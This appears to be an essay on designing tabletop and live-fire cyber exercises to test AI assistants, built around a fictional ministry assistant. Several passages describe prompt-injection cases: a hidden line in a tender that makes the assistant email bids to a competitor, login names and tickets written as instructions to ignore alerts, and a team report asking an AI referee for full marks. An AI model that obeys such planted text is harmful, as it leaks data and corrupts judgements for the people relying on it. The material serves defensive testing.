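If the script includes a leak whether or not the ministry's assistant follows hidden instructions, the probability of hearing about a leak is 1 in both cases. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1, so hearing about the leak doesn't change the odds that the assistant follows hidden instructions.

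The other premises have exceptions. A facilitator could connect a real assistant and read out whatever it produces, which would make premises 1 and 2 false. The exercise would then include a small technical test, and its value as evidence about AI would depend on how closely that assistant resembled the ministry's. An author could also base the injects on a laboratory test or a past incident, so that different facts would have led to different injects. The evidence would then come from the test or incident, and playing the scenario would add nothing to it.

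The players are a more interesting exception. At Reston, several of them worked for companies that build AI models. If one of them had said that no model could do what the inject described, or that her company's model had done something worse the month before, the organisers would have learned something about AI that they had not written into the exercise. Such a comment is expert testimony, not an observation of a system, but an organiser can record it and have it tested later. The facilitator can easily encourage these comments by asking after each inject whether anyone finds it implausible, and why.

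One paper that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed criticizes tabletop exercises in general because designers simplify messy problems during planning, so players meet only problems with obvious solutions. It proposes that players bring their own unsolved problems and work out during the exercise how to make them manageable. For an AI incident, this would reduce the designer's control over which failures come up, but it would not show how often those failures occur.

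### What the players reveal about their organisation

The objection does not apply to anything the author did not write. Suppose the ministry holds a tabletop for its own staff. The facilitator opens with a phone call from a losing bidder, who says a competitor knew his price. After some discussion the players suspect the assistant, and someone proposes switching it off. The head of IT thinks the procurement department has to agree, because it paid for the service. The procurement director had thought IT could switch it off at any time. The facilitator then asks which text the assistant had read before it sent the email. The ministry's log records the email but not the retrieved passages, which only the provider keeps, and nobody at the table has a phone number for reaching the provider after six o'clock.

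The leak is fictional, but the missing number, the dispute over authority and the gap in the log are real. The scenario's author could not have created them if the ministry's arrangements had been in order. A team with a working number is much more likely to produce it when asked than a team without one, so the team's answer is evidence of whether it has one.

According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA issued an alert on 30 November 2026 about attackers who use AI agents. It urged organisations to exercise their response plans regularly, name the people who have authority to contain an attack, and make sure that security teams can preserve evidence quickly. Authority over an AI service is harder to settle than authority over an infected laptop, because the uncertainty lasts longer. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the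 American intelligence agencies, warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. It advises organisations to prepare a short-term containment plan for each system before deployment, covering what to do with the system during those weeks. A tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to discover that the ministry has no such plan, or that its plan is to switch the system off, which would leave many staff unable to find the travel rules.

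The players may also disagree about whether an AI incident has occurred, because published definitions differ a good deal. The playbook's definition covers events that, "without lawful authority", jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of connected systems and information. In-Q-Tel defines an AI incident as undesirable or unexpected behaviour that causes immediate or potential harm to people or property, whether or not anybody intended it. The table applies these definitions, and the two categories that Raunak and Cihon propose, to events at the ministry.

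| Event | Playbook definition | In-Q-Tel definition | Proposed NIST category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden line in a tender makes the assistant mail the bids to a competitor | Incident | Incident | Attack on AI |
| The assistant quotes an old threshold and an official signs an unlawful contract | Probably not | Incident | Misuse or malfunction |
| The assistant summarises a redundancy memo for a clerk | Arguable, since its account was allowed to open the memo | Incident | Arguable |
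| A criminal uses a public chatbot to write phishing emails to staff | Probably not | Doubtful, since the chatbot did what its user asked | Misuse or malfunction |

Some of these verdicts are debatable, and a tabletop exercise can reveal disagreements about them before a real incident does. If the security team uses a definition like the playbook's, it may never hear about the unlawful contract, because the official who signed it would not think to call the team.

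Organisers can measure the disagreement by asking each player to write down a verdict before the discussion begins. Suppose that seven of 12 players call the redundancy memo an AI incident and five do not. Of the 66 possible pairs of players, 7 × 5 = 35 disagree, or 53%. If the organisers instead ask the whole table at once, the junior players will tend to agree with the director, and the measured disagreement will be much lower than the actual disagreement.

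Findings about organisations need two precautions. First, the players must represent their own organisation, with its real plans and contracts. Staff playing a fictional firm such as Novatrade Capital may lack a telephone number only because the scenario didn't include one. Second, the players must decide for themselves what to do, even if the AI's actions are scripted. If the script requires the airport to evacuate, the organisers cannot learn whether its staff would have recognised the false alarm.

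The players should be the people who would be on duty in a real incident. A company's head of security probably knows somebody at CISA personally, while the analyst on the night shift has only the contact list. An exercise for senior experts may therefore miss some of the organisation's gaps, though any it does find are likely to be real.

### Words and deeds

Another objection is that players only say what they would do, without having to do it. A player can say "we would disable the assistant's account" in a few seconds, but in a real incident somebody has to find the right administrator, persuade her that the matter is urgent and deal with complaints from everybody who was using the assistant. The attacker can keep acting during that delay. MeriTalk's report on the CISA alert cites research by Elastic, a company that sells security software, in which attackers used stolen credentials an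 average of eight minutes after the first infection.

The facilitator can ask players to prove many of their statements. A player who says she would call the provider can dial the number, and one who says the log would contain the retrieved passages can open yesterday's log. Each check takes a few minutes and lets the facilitator observe what happens instead of relying on what the player expects. These checks don't work for acts that would do damage, such as disconnecting a service that thousands of people are using, or for decisions that depend on fear and fatigue.

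For decisions of that sort, researchers can run the same game many times and vary one feature at random. The best-known example, from research on nuclear crises, is *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), which reports wargames in which 580 players acted in teams as the leaders of a state in a crisis. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own command system was vulnerable to one. The games gave little support to the common fear that leaders who doubt their own systems will strike first while they still can. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons, although vulnerability encouraged some to delegate the decision in advance or automate it. The greater danger came from teams that had the cyber weapon and trusted it too much, which encouraged more aggressive attacks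 on the enemy's nuclear forces.

No player in these games faced a real nuclear war, so the share of teams that chose to attack is weak evidence of how often real leaders would. The comparison between conditions is more robust because all the teams were only talking about what they would do. If talking exaggerates boldness equally in every condition, the difference between the groups is still in the right direction.

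The same design would suit the ministry. Suppose the organisers want to know whether teams act faster when a written rule names who may switch off the assistant. They assign teams at random to play with or without the rule, and record whether each team orders a shutdown within an hour. Say 80% of teams with the rule do so, compared with 50% of teams without it. If, in each group, 60% of the teams that give the order would also give it in a real incident, the shares fall to 48% and 30%. The rule still helps, but the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18.

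The conclusion fails if the rule changes what players say they would do more than what they would actually do. Players given a rule may recite it without much thought, while those who order a shutdown without one have had to convince themselves. If only half of the first group would follow through in a real incident, but 90% of the second, the shares who would actually shut the assistant down would be 40% and 45%, and the rule would do slight harm. Random assignment cannot exclude this. The organisers would have to compare a few of the games with unannounced drills in which staff actually switch off a copy of the assistant.

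Repetition also requires the facilitator to be consistent. One paper in the review by Vykopal and colleagues found that facilitators could hold back a group either by doing something they should not have done or by leaving out something they should have done. As in a live-fire exercise, a fixed script helps prevent facilitators from giving some teams more help than others, and a second person can score the written decisions without knowing which version a team played. The main obstacle is the number of games needed, since only a very large difference between versions would stand out among 16 teams. Sixteen afternoons with five officials each is a lot to ask of a ministry, but a live-fire exercise of the same size would require far more.

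### Language models as players

Human players are expensive, so it is tempting to replace them with software. Before current language models, one exercise in the review by Vykopal and colleagues had trainees deal with virtual participants by choosing from a fixed list of actions, and another project used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to turn news about real incidents into scenarios. A current model can play several roles, such as the head of IT, the press officer and the minister, in a thousand games overnight.

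In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to national security experts and to OpenAI models of the time. The overall pattern of decisions was similar, but the models differed from the experts on particular actions and could be more aggressive, depending on the model and the instructions. When the researchers had a model write out the discussion among the players, the players agreed with each other far too readily. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Such easy agreement is a serious defect in a tabletop exercise on AI incidents, because much of the value lies in seeing how departments disagree.

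Those models are now several generations old, and later systems are better at predicting individual people. Binz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in psychology experiments, and reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models. But the participants did short laboratory tasks individually, usually with a small set of options, whereas a crisis team has to reach a decision through discussion, without a list of options prepared in advance.

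In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline. No human teams played the same games, so the study cannot show how differently people would have acted. It does show that a detail of a game's design, such as a deadline, can considerably change how a model behaves. An organiser who relied on model players could mistake the effect of such a detail for a finding about crises.

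Running a thousand games with one model gives a precise estimate of what that model does with that prompt, but it is not equivalent to testing a thousand teams. If the model is more willing than real officials to switch off the assistant, further games will not correct that bias. Organisers could check for it by running a few dozen games with people and comparing the results, and they would have to repeat the check whenever they changed the model or the scenario.

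Language models that play the participants are useful for rehearsing an exercise. An organiser can run a draft scenario through a model 50 times and discover that an inject gives away the answer, or that the story stalls if the team switches off the assistant in the first ten minutes. Models are least useful for the findings that tabletops support best, such as that the real duty officer's contact list may not have been updated since 2024. A model playing the duty officer has no list unless the organisers supply one, and without it will probably invent a helpful contact at the provider.

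## What live-fire exercises can show about AI services under attack

A live-fire exercise can show whether the ministry's assistant would mail out the bids, provided the exercise uses a working assistant. A tabletop exercise cannot, because its script fixes the outcome in advance. In the live-fire version, the red team sends the poisoned tender, an official asks for a summary, and the organisers see what the assistant does. The result is useful only if the exercise's records would show a failure of the assistant, and the organisers of most live-fire exercises chose what to record with servers and networks in mind.

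### What the organisers record

Unlike victims of real attacks, the organisers of an exercise know when each attack began and which machine it targeted. They can compare this with the blue team's incident reports to work out how long detection took and which attacks nobody noticed.

Live-fire exercises also keep score. At Locked Shields, according to Tallinn University of Technology (2024), software agents check that services are available, the red team scores losses of confidentiality and integrity, and a separate team of simulated users checks that the services work. Reporting, legal questions, forensic tasks and dealings with the media are scored separately. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2020) describes how the organisers measure the availability of each service and pass the result to the overall scoreboard. Attackers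 prove a loss of confidentiality by producing a flag, which is a simple kind of planted secret. The organisers hide this string of characters on a machine, and an attacker can produce it only after getting in.

Suppose the ministry's assistant were on such a network and mailed the bids to the red team. The software agents would still get a reply and record the assistant as available, and the simulated officials would still get their hotel rates. The blue team would lose points for confidentiality if the bid folder contained a flag, but the scoreboard would not show that the assistant had handed it over. Without a flag in the folder, the team might lose no points for the leak. The assistant's summary of the redundancy memo for a clerk would not change any score, because no attacker was involved.

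| Record | AI failures it would show | AI failures it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Red team's attack times | How soon after the tender arrived the bids came out | Leaks and errors without an attacker |
| Network and system logs | An email to an outside address | The passage that led the assistant to send it, unless the service logs what it retrieves |
| Availability checks | An outage at the provider, or a blue team switching the assistant off | Leaks, false answers and wrong actions |
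| Simulated users | Refusals and useless answers, and false ones if the user knows the right answer | Confidential text in an otherwise good answer, unless someone has listed who may see what |
| Incident reports | Failures that the blue team noticed | Failures that it did not notice |
| Questionnaires | Whether players say they trusted the assistant | Whether they checked its answers |

Attack times are only as accurate as the red team's notes. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes a range exercise with much fuller records. Each attacker played two eight-hour sessions while the researchers collected keystrokes, command histories, network traffic and alerts. The researchers also surveyed the attackers every hour, and the attackers wrote down which techniques they intended to use, which they applied, and why. Intentions matter because an attack that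 nobody carried out leaves no trace on the network. If the notes show that the attackers considered the ministry's assistant but attacked the mail server instead, a week without leaks is little evidence that the assistant can resist attack.

Some organisers publish their data. Dijk, Melella and colleagues released a data set from the rehearsal for Locked Shields 2024 with *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (2025). It contains more than 6 million log entries and 20 million network flows (records of one machine talking to another) from 31.6 hours, and covers some 13,000 network addresses, 372 of them the red team's. The malicious traffic is labelled, so a researcher can run a detection tool on the data and count its mistakes. Suricata, a widely used detection tool, raised many alarms when no attack was under way.

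Network flows would be of little help with the poisoned tender, because the assistant's email would leave from the ministry's own mail server, like thousands of others, and a flow record doesn't include an email's contents. For an AI service, the organisers would also have to publish the questions, the retrieved passages and the tool requests.

### Automated defenders at Locked Shields

Published work on AI at Locked Shields is mostly about defence. *Towards an AI-powered Player in Cyber Defence Exercises* (Meier et al., 2021) proposes a blue team with no human members. Sensors collect network traffic, event logs and users' support tickets, and store them in a shared database. AI models analyse the data, and a control program decides whether to act, for example by changing a firewall rule or restarting a machine. Language models have since made parts of this design look much easier. Dijk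 and colleagues suggest starting with models that turn support tickets into commands, write reports, correct faulty settings and combine information from several sources.

The paper is a research plan. It warns that a model may invent facts, which is worse in a fully automated team because no human is there to notice. An attacker might also manipulate a defender's model with network access into issuing malicious commands.

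An attacker could easily reach such a model. A log of failed logins usually contains the typed user name, so a red-teamer could try to log in under a name that reads like an instruction to ignore the next alert. A support ticket would be even easier to use, since the model is supposed to act on it. Locked Shields would be a good place to test whether the model would follow such instructions, but Dijk and colleagues do not report a test.

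The 2026 rehearsal took place on 25 and 26 March with 16 blue teams (University of Tartu, 2026). Pihelgas (2026), who also worked on the scoring system and the 2024 data set, writes on the website of the software company Dynatrace that the teams faced about 6,000 attacks. He belonged to a joint AI research team from the NATO centre and Swiss and Dutch defence institutions. The team used the exercise to explore how AI agents can help defenders, such as by sorting alerts, adding context to them and picking out the incidents most likely to affect a service's availability. In one experiment, several machines had the same vulnerability, and the agents found it independently at slightly different stages.

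Pihelgas concludes that the agents could have been much faster if they had shared information. That is plausible, but he does not report a run in which they did. Such a run could also measure the risk that false information planted by an attacker in one agent would spread to the others. The defenders used AI as a tool in this rehearsal, and his post gives no figures on its failures, such as how many real attacks the agents dismissed. Meier's *AI Village Demo Presentation* describes the project's software as early-stage prototypes.

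The main exercise followed in April, with more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations. NATO CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) mentions AI "across key components of the exercise" without naming them. A representative of the centre told the magazine Janes that the most novel lesson was that language models had become a "massive force multiplier" for both attack and defence (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*). The centre's director wanted the lessons turned into real-world readiness as AI changes both attack and defence (Kovacs, 2026, *Locked Shields 2026*).

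These remarks treat AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, not as a target. To support the claim that AI is a "force multiplier", the organisers would need to compare teams that differed only in their access to language models. The representative was probably reporting what experienced organisers saw, which is some evidence, but the organisers have not published measurements of how much AI helped or what went wrong with it.

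### Defence Cyber Marvel and CyberDome

*Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026* (Garside, 2026) is the fullest public description of AI services in a live-fire exercise. It covers what the security company Elastic built for the British Ministry of Defence's exercise of 9 to 13 February 2026. More than 2,500 people from 29 countries took part, with up to 40 blue teams. Elastic supplied both the monitoring software and the AI, so the account reflects the company's view of its own products.

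Each blue team had an assistant that could explain an alert, suggest next steps and help draft an incident report. Another function grouped hundreds of alerts into a few probable attacks. Elastic also built three agents for the exercise. One answered general questions from any participant, one gave the red teams advice from their playbooks and from lists of known weaknesses in the range, and one helped the white team compare blue-team reports with the scenario and the scoring criteria. Defenders, attackers and referees all had AI tools, but Garside does not mention any attack on the AI services.

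The teams all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model then about a year old. It ran in Amazon's London data centres rather than on the range, and the organisers opened a controlled link to it. Each team had its own account and could not connect another model, so every request could be traced to a team. A central log recorded each request and each time a filter was triggered. The filters blocked discussion of real classified operations, along with personal data such as names, phone numbers and IP addresses. An IP address is one of the first things a security analyst would ask about, so the filters may have blocked legitimate questions. The log should show how often this happened, but Garside does not report it.

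Elastic's general agent searched documents with the permissions of the person asking, so it should not have been able to retrieve the redundancy memo for a clerk who lacked access to it. The ministry's assistant, which uses a single broad account, could show her the memo. Using the person's own permissions protects against this kind of leak, but a hidden instruction could still make the agent misuse anything that person is allowed to see.

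Garside reports 2,797 conversations, or about one per participant over the week, and 785 million tokens, the small units of text in which providers measure use. These figures show that people used the services, but not whether the answers were right. The organisers could have estimated the error rate from the log. If experts checked 200 randomly chosen conversations and found errors in 20, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a margin of about four percentage points. They would have to take the sample before the data disappeared, and the blue teams' monitoring data lasted only ten days.

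The only test for leaks that he describes took place before the exercise. Elastic set up 50 separate workspaces with 6,000 machines and observed no data crossing between workspaces. That is evidence about how the platform separates teams, but not about what an assistant discloses in an answer. The exercise's scoring covered system availability, attack detection, incident reporting and restoration, so a team could still have come first if its assistant had leaked a secret without anyone noticing.

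The agent for referees could have been biased by the blue teams' reports, which were part of its input. The teams wanted a good score, and one could have hidden a line in its report asking for full marks. Even without cheating, a model that rates fluent reports more highly would favour teams that used an assistant to write theirs. Organisers can check for both problems by having a second referee score a sample of the reports without AI.

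The Israeli and American militaries held the eleventh CyberDome exercise in the United States, with more than 100 specialists taking part. UA.News' *Israel and US hold first AI-focused CyberDome exercise* reports that it was the first in the series to include AI, both in the defenders' tools and in the attack scenarios. NDTV's *इजरायली और अमेरिकी सेना ने पहली बार साइबर रक्षा अभ्यास में AI* cites an Israeli officer who said that AI covered both the defensive and the offensive side. "Attack scenarios" probably means attacks carried out with AI, though it could include attacks on AI. Neither outlet reports a measured risk.

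### The price of an attack

Exercises reveal little about AI services partly because attacks take a long time to prepare. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert red-teamers needed up to 30 person-months to create two attack paths for CIDeX 2025, a three-day exercise on defending critical infrastructure in Singapore. An attack path is a chain of steps that takes the attacker from outside the network to a goal, such as control of the server that manages everyone's accounts. At that rate, an attack on the ministry's assistant could take up to 15 person-months that would otherwise go to attacks on the power grid, and the organisers would hardly have time to prepare ten versions of it.

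Tung and colleagues, who work for the Singapore Armed Forces, built a system called AEGIS to reduce the work of planning attacks for exercises. It has full access to the exercise network, where it lists the installed software, searches the internet for known flaws and tests each flaw separately. A search program then chains together the flaws that worked by actually running the attacks, which takes 10 to 20 minutes per step. AEGIS cut the planning work from months to days. The organisers used AI to plan attacks, and no AI service was a target.

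AEGIS checks for success itself rather than relying on the language model's report. The model has to create a file in a particular place on the target machine, and AEGIS checks through a separate connection whether the file is there. Organisers who test an assistant should be equally strict. If the assistant says it has sent an email, only the mail server's record or a planted secret in the red team's mailbox proves that it did.

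AEGIS would need changes before it could plan an attack on the ministry's assistant. The attack paths it generated relied mainly on published flaws in particular programs. The ministry's weakness comes from combining a model, an account with broad access and an email tool, and no public database lists that combination. A poisoned tender can be written in minutes, but it takes time to build the office around it, with staff who have a reason to open it.

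Organisers can also reuse an attack. Dijk and colleagues complain that holding an exercise once a year slows research, and they want an environment where tests can run repeatedly without a human red team. AI services suit this well because, after the exercise, organisers could send the recorded tenders and tickets to a fresh copy of the assistant a hundred times, and again whenever the provider changes the model. The replay would not include an attacker who adapts to failure, so it would test the assistant better against known attacks than against new ones.

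### Asking the players

Organisers usually hand out a questionnaire after an exercise. Tung and colleagues point out that hardly anyone checks whether these questionnaires measure what they are supposed to measure. They criticise the questionnaire published for Lore, the automated red team in Holm and Reuben's experiment, because it used only one question each for perceived learning and realism. With a single question, researchers can't tell a real difference from an effect of the wording.

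Their own questionnaire has 12 questions about perceived learning, engagement, believability and challenge. The answers fit these four subjects well in a factor analysis, which tests whether answers to questions on the same subject vary together. At CIDeX, six blue teams each faced two attack scenarios written by people and one by AEGIS, without knowing which was which. Average ratings for the human and AEGIS scenarios differed by less than 0.05 standard deviations on all four subjects. The researchers had decided to treat any difference within half a standard deviation as equivalent, and the 90% intervals lay well inside that limit. This result supports a claim of similarity, whereas Holm and Reuben's non-significant results could not.

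Of the 129 people who experienced an AEGIS scenario, only 75 gave usable answers, and the other 42% may have felt differently. The AEGIS attacks compromised three or four machines, while the human-written ones compromised 11 and 28. Tung and colleagues suggest that simple attacks may be enough for training. People studying risk have reason for caution, though, because players can give the same ratings to attacks that differ greatly in the damage they do.

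The same problem would arise if the ministry asked its officials whether they had relied too much on the assistant. Even a validated question would measure only their opinion of their own behaviour. The document store can log whether an official opened the source document before signing the contract, which is a better measure.

### Months of attacks in two days

Locked Shields 2026 involved about 8,000 attacks over two days. If that is the total for all 16 teams, each team faced about 500, or one every six minutes even if the attacks continued through both nights. No ministry faces attacks at that rate. Defenders in an exercise also expect to be attacked, which changes how they behave.

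Attacks are much more frequent in a live-fire exercise than in normal work, so a larger share of an AI tool's alarms will be correct. Suppose a tool flags 90% of malicious emails and 1% of harmless ones. If one email in ten is malicious during the exercise, then of 1,000 emails the tool correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags nine, so 91% of its alarms are right. At the real ministry, perhaps one email in 10,000 is malicious. Of a million emails, the tool correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are right. Staff who trusted the tool during the exercise would soon learn to ignore it at work.

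Organisers can correct for this by reporting the two error rates separately, so that a reader can recalculate the result for a normal office. This assumes that attacks are as hard to spot in the exercise as in the office, but Dijk and colleagues say that real attacks are more subtle and draw on more strategies. *StealthCup* (2025) addresses this with a contest designed around evading detection, and its organisers have published the recorded data and a description of the infrastructure for others to reuse. The ministry's exercise could award the red team points only if it got the bids without the blue team noticing within a day.

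Attackers also keep their best techniques for real use. An exploit for a flaw that the software's maker does not know about is valuable, and using it in an exercise would reveal it. Kasak (2024) listed how to simulate such exploits among the open problems from Locked Shields 2013. At Defence Cyber Marvel, the organisers compensated for the lack of such exploits by weakening the defence. They set Elastic's protection software to report attacks without stopping them until late in the week, and switched off its memory protection, which would have found most of the red teams' tools. The red teams' success rate under these conditions means little outside the exercise. Prompt injection probably needs less of this compensation, because an attacker can write a new hidden instruction in minutes and loses little by revealing it, so the assistant could keep its normal protections during the exercise.

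Some failures of AI services take longer to develop than any exercise lasts. Staff may check an assistant's answers carefully in the first week but hardly at all after six months without an obvious error, so a five-day exercise is poor evidence about their long-term habits. Organisers could have simulated staff use the service for several weeks before the red team arrives. This would fill its logs and data sources, but it would not make real players complacent.

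### The same attacks for everyone

Without a rule about fairness, red teams focus on the teams they can break into. Slides by Sandia, an American national laboratory, describe a defence competition in which the attackers concentrated on the teams that were easy to hack. At a similar competition, described in slides from the security conference Kernelcon (2020), average teams got more attention from the red team than others did. The winners liked the scoring but thought the event was poor for learning, and one team that the attackers could not get into asked them afterwards to run through all their attacks with its defences lowered. The number of leaks per team in such a competition depends partly on how much attention the attackers gave each team.

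Sandia gave the red teams standard laptops and scripted exploits for every scored vulnerability, and required them to collect data, so that they would evaluate the blue teams instead of trying to beat them. This makes comparisons between teams much fairer, but real attackers do not treat their victims equally. A criminal gang moves on to an easier target, while a foreign intelligence service that wants these particular bids will keep trying for months.

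Equal treatment matters more for AI services than for most software, because small changes in wording can decide whether an injection works. If each new version of the hidden line had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 78% of the time (1 − 0.97^50). A test with a single scripted tender could therefore make an assistant look safe when a patient attacker could compromise it in an afternoon. The organisers can allow for persistence and still treat the blue teams equally by giving the red team the same number of attempts against each, say one scripted and 50 free. They should report the results of both, with the number of attempts next to the success rate.

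### Points for staying online

Organisers reward uptime because a team could otherwise protect its network by switching it off. *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016) explains how the contest at the hacker convention DEF CON prevents this. The organisers test each team's services regularly. They subtract the value of the flags a team has lost from the value of those it has captured, then multiply the result by an availability score.

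This rule can give a team a higher score for running a leaking assistant than for switching it off. Suppose a team has captured flags worth 100 points, and its assistant is one of five services that count equally. If the team keeps the assistant running and loses a flag worth 10 points, it scores (100 − 10) × 1 = 90. If it switches the assistant off, it keeps the flag but scores 100 × 0.8 = 80. A sensible team therefore leaves the assistant on. The organisers would be wrong to conclude from this that security staff underestimate leaks, because the players have responded correctly to the scoring rule.

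AI defenders can pick up the same preference. One task the research team explored at the 2026 rehearsal was prioritizing the incidents most likely to affect availability. That suits an exercise that rewards uptime, but an agent with this priority might rank an assistant that is quietly mailing out bids near the bottom.

Simulated users help somewhat, because they check that a service is useful as well as reachable. But the scoring has to change to handle decisions about shutting a service down. The organisers could let a team take the assistant offline without penalty if it gives a reason, tells the users and offers them another way to find the travel rules. They could also publish separate scores for confidentiality, availability and reporting. Readers could then see if a team kept its assistant running all week but lost the bids on the first day.

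### Networks without a past

An exercise network is usually new, so whatever its size, it lacks the history of a real organisation's network. At the competition described by Kernelcon, each team had five machines and the attackers had about eight hours. Locked Shields gives each team more than 140 machines to defend, which is closer to a real organisation.

Many of an AI service's risks come from documents and access lists left over from earlier work. The ministry's assistant can quote an old procurement threshold only if the old guidance is still in the document store. It can send an internal explanation to contractors only if somebody once added them to a distribution list and forgot about it. An exercise with 200 tidy documents and correct permissions will therefore tend to understate leakage and wrong output. If the organisers add flaws on purpose, they will find those flaws, but the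 number of leaks will depend on how many they added.

Builders also introduce weaknesses by accident. Before CIDeX 2025, for example, AEGIS found open ports, default passwords and lax firewall rules. These weaknesses are real, but they come from setting up a network in a hurry, and an office network that has changed over many years has different ones.

AI tools for defenders have a related difficulty, because many of them look for departures from normal behaviour and a new network has no normal behaviour yet. A tool that performs badly on the first morning might do well after a month of ordinary traffic. Kasak's list from 2013 already included generating legitimate traffic and simulating users. If the network has an assistant, the simulated users also need plausible questions to ask and a document store with years of accumulated clutter, which the organisers have to construct or copy from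 a real office.

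## How to build a realistic simulated AI service

Organisers cannot copy a whole ministry into a cyber range, so they have to decide which parts of its AI assistant need high fidelity. Fidelity is how closely a part of the simulation matches the real one in the ways that matter to the exercise's question. To study how officials cope when the provider's computers fail, organisers can reproduce the failed service with a chat window that shows an error message, without a language model. To test whether a hidden line of text in a tender can make the assistant email out the bids, they need the same model, search function and email permissions as the ministry's assistant, but the chat window could be a plain text box.

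Organisers may not know in advance which similarities to the real service matter, because the most interesting failures are unexpected. That is a good reason to copy the service as completely as possible when the aim is to discover unknown failures. The assistant's instructions and tools can be easy to copy. At Defence Cyber Marvel, according to Garside, a single configuration file defined them for the general assistant, and a ministry with such a file could install it on the range. The documents and access rights around the assistant take much longer to reproduce, but organisers with a narrow question can skip some of that work.

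### Why one fake layer can spoil the result

For the hidden line to work, the search function has to find the tender, the model has to follow the line, the filters have to let the email through, and the assistant's permissions have to allow it to send. The probability of a leak is therefore a product:

P(leak) = P(tender found) × P(line followed, once found) × P(filters miss the email) × P(permissions allow it)

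An exercise can use exactly the same model as the ministry and still measure the wrong leak rate. Say the real figures at the ministry are 50%, 30%, 40% and 100%, which gives a leak rate of 6%. If the exercise has so few documents that the search always finds the tender, the measured rate doubles to 12%. If the organisers also leave out the filters, it rises to 30%, five times the true figure. If a careful technician gives the assistant a new account that cannot send mail outside the ministry, it falls to zero.

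### The model and its instructions

If the exercise uses a fake model, or a different model from the ministry's, the organisers cannot reliably learn how often the ministry's assistant follows hidden instructions, invents a threshold or chooses the wrong tool. The version matters too, because a provider may sell successive versions under one product name.

The organisers should copy the standing instructions of the ministry's assistant word for word. If they add a warning about hidden text in documents, they can no longer tell how the real assistant would respond to such text. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments where AI agents attacked and defended simulated networks, and every defending agent had the same general instructions. On a network from a military intelligence scenario, one defender kept the attackers out of all 15 machines. On a company network, the same defender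 reduced the number of compromised machines by only 45%. The paper attributes the weaker result to instructions that were not specific enough to the network. No defender had tailored instructions, so this explanation is untested, but it is plausible enough to make copying the real text worthwhile.

### A document store with a past

A tidy document store can hide errors, and how many it hides depends on how the assistant searches it. One search tool at Defence Cyber Marvel returned the ten documents that best matched a question. Suppose the ministry's assistant does the same, and the store holds the current procurement guidance and 14 old versions that match equally well. If the search in effect picks ten of the 15 at random, it returns the current version only two-thirds of the time. Without the old versions, it would always return the current one, so a finding that the assistant quotes the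 right threshold would not show that it can do so when old versions are present.

Copying the ministry's real documents would produce authentic clutter, but it would also expose personal data and secrets to the red team, and possibly to the model's provider. A language model can write thousands of substitutes cheaply, but if asked for an outdated travel policy, it may well write one with the current rates. *ScenarioForge* (2026) deals with a similar problem in building whole ranges, where a model may propose unavailable software or incompatible versions. The system builds what the model proposes, checks what is actually running, and identifies the stage at which any failure arose. Organisers can check documents in a similar way by searching the finished store through the assistant's own account and confirming that the old rates turn up.

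The organisers also need to know how many flawed documents to include. If the ministry checks its own documents and finds that 12% are out of date and 3% are open to too many people, a simulated store of 5,000 documents should contain about 600 outdated ones and 150 with lax access. The ministry has to share only these counts, not the documents themselves. The number of leaks in the exercise then reflects the ministry's real habits rather than the organisers' choice of flaws.

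How a document enters the store also affects what an exercise can show. At Defence Cyber Marvel, each blue team could add documents to its assistant's knowledge base, and the general assistant looked for new collections at the start of every conversation. This would make it easy for organisers to introduce a document during play. It would also help an attacker who had taken over an account with permission to add documents. If the organisers of the ministry's exercise load the poisoned tender straight into the store, they bypass the mail filter and the clerk who would have filed it. They can then study what happens after such a document arrives, but not how likely it is to arrive.

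### Planted secrets

Organisers should plant a different secret for every team and every sensitive folder, so that any secret found in the red team's mailbox identifies the team and folder it came from. With 16 teams and five folders, they need 80 secrets. The false records have to look ordinary, because a file with a strange name might attract the blue team's attention or change how the model treats it.

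An exact search for the secret can miss a leak. The assistant might write "about €4.8 million" instead of €4,817,263, or translate the bid. One remedy is to put several odd details in each record, such as an unusual company name, a delivery date on a public holiday and a clause about storing snowploughs. A summary will probably keep at least one of them.

Planted secrets are also poor at detecting small leaks. If 40 of the 20,000 documents in the store contain a secret, a leak of one random document has a 0.2% chance of including one, and a leak of 500 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.998^500). The organisers should therefore put the secrets in the documents whose loss would matter most, and read a sample of the assistant's outgoing mail.

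### Tools, permissions and user identities

To produce findings about harmful actions, the exercise needs a working mail server with the ministry's distribution lists, although every address on them can be fictional. A stub, a small program that accepts the assistant's request and replies "sent" without sending anything, would show what the assistant tried to do. But when the assistant emailed the internal explanation to "project group", the log would contain only the name of the list, and nobody would discover that the list includes outside contractors.

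The assistant's permissions should match those in the ministry's real systems, including any granted by mistake. Technicians who build a cyber range from scratch tend to create a new account with sensible permissions, so a finding that the assistant does not leak data applies only to that account. The ministry can avoid this by exporting its real access list and replacing each person's name with a fictional one, which preserves the pattern of access.

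The simulated officials need separate identities for the same reason. If they all log in as "user1", the organisers cannot tell whether the assistant shows people information they are not entitled to see. At least a few different users, such as a clerk, a head of department, an IT administrator and a contractor, should ask the same question about the office move. If the assistant gives all four the same summary of the confidential memo, it is ignoring who is asking.

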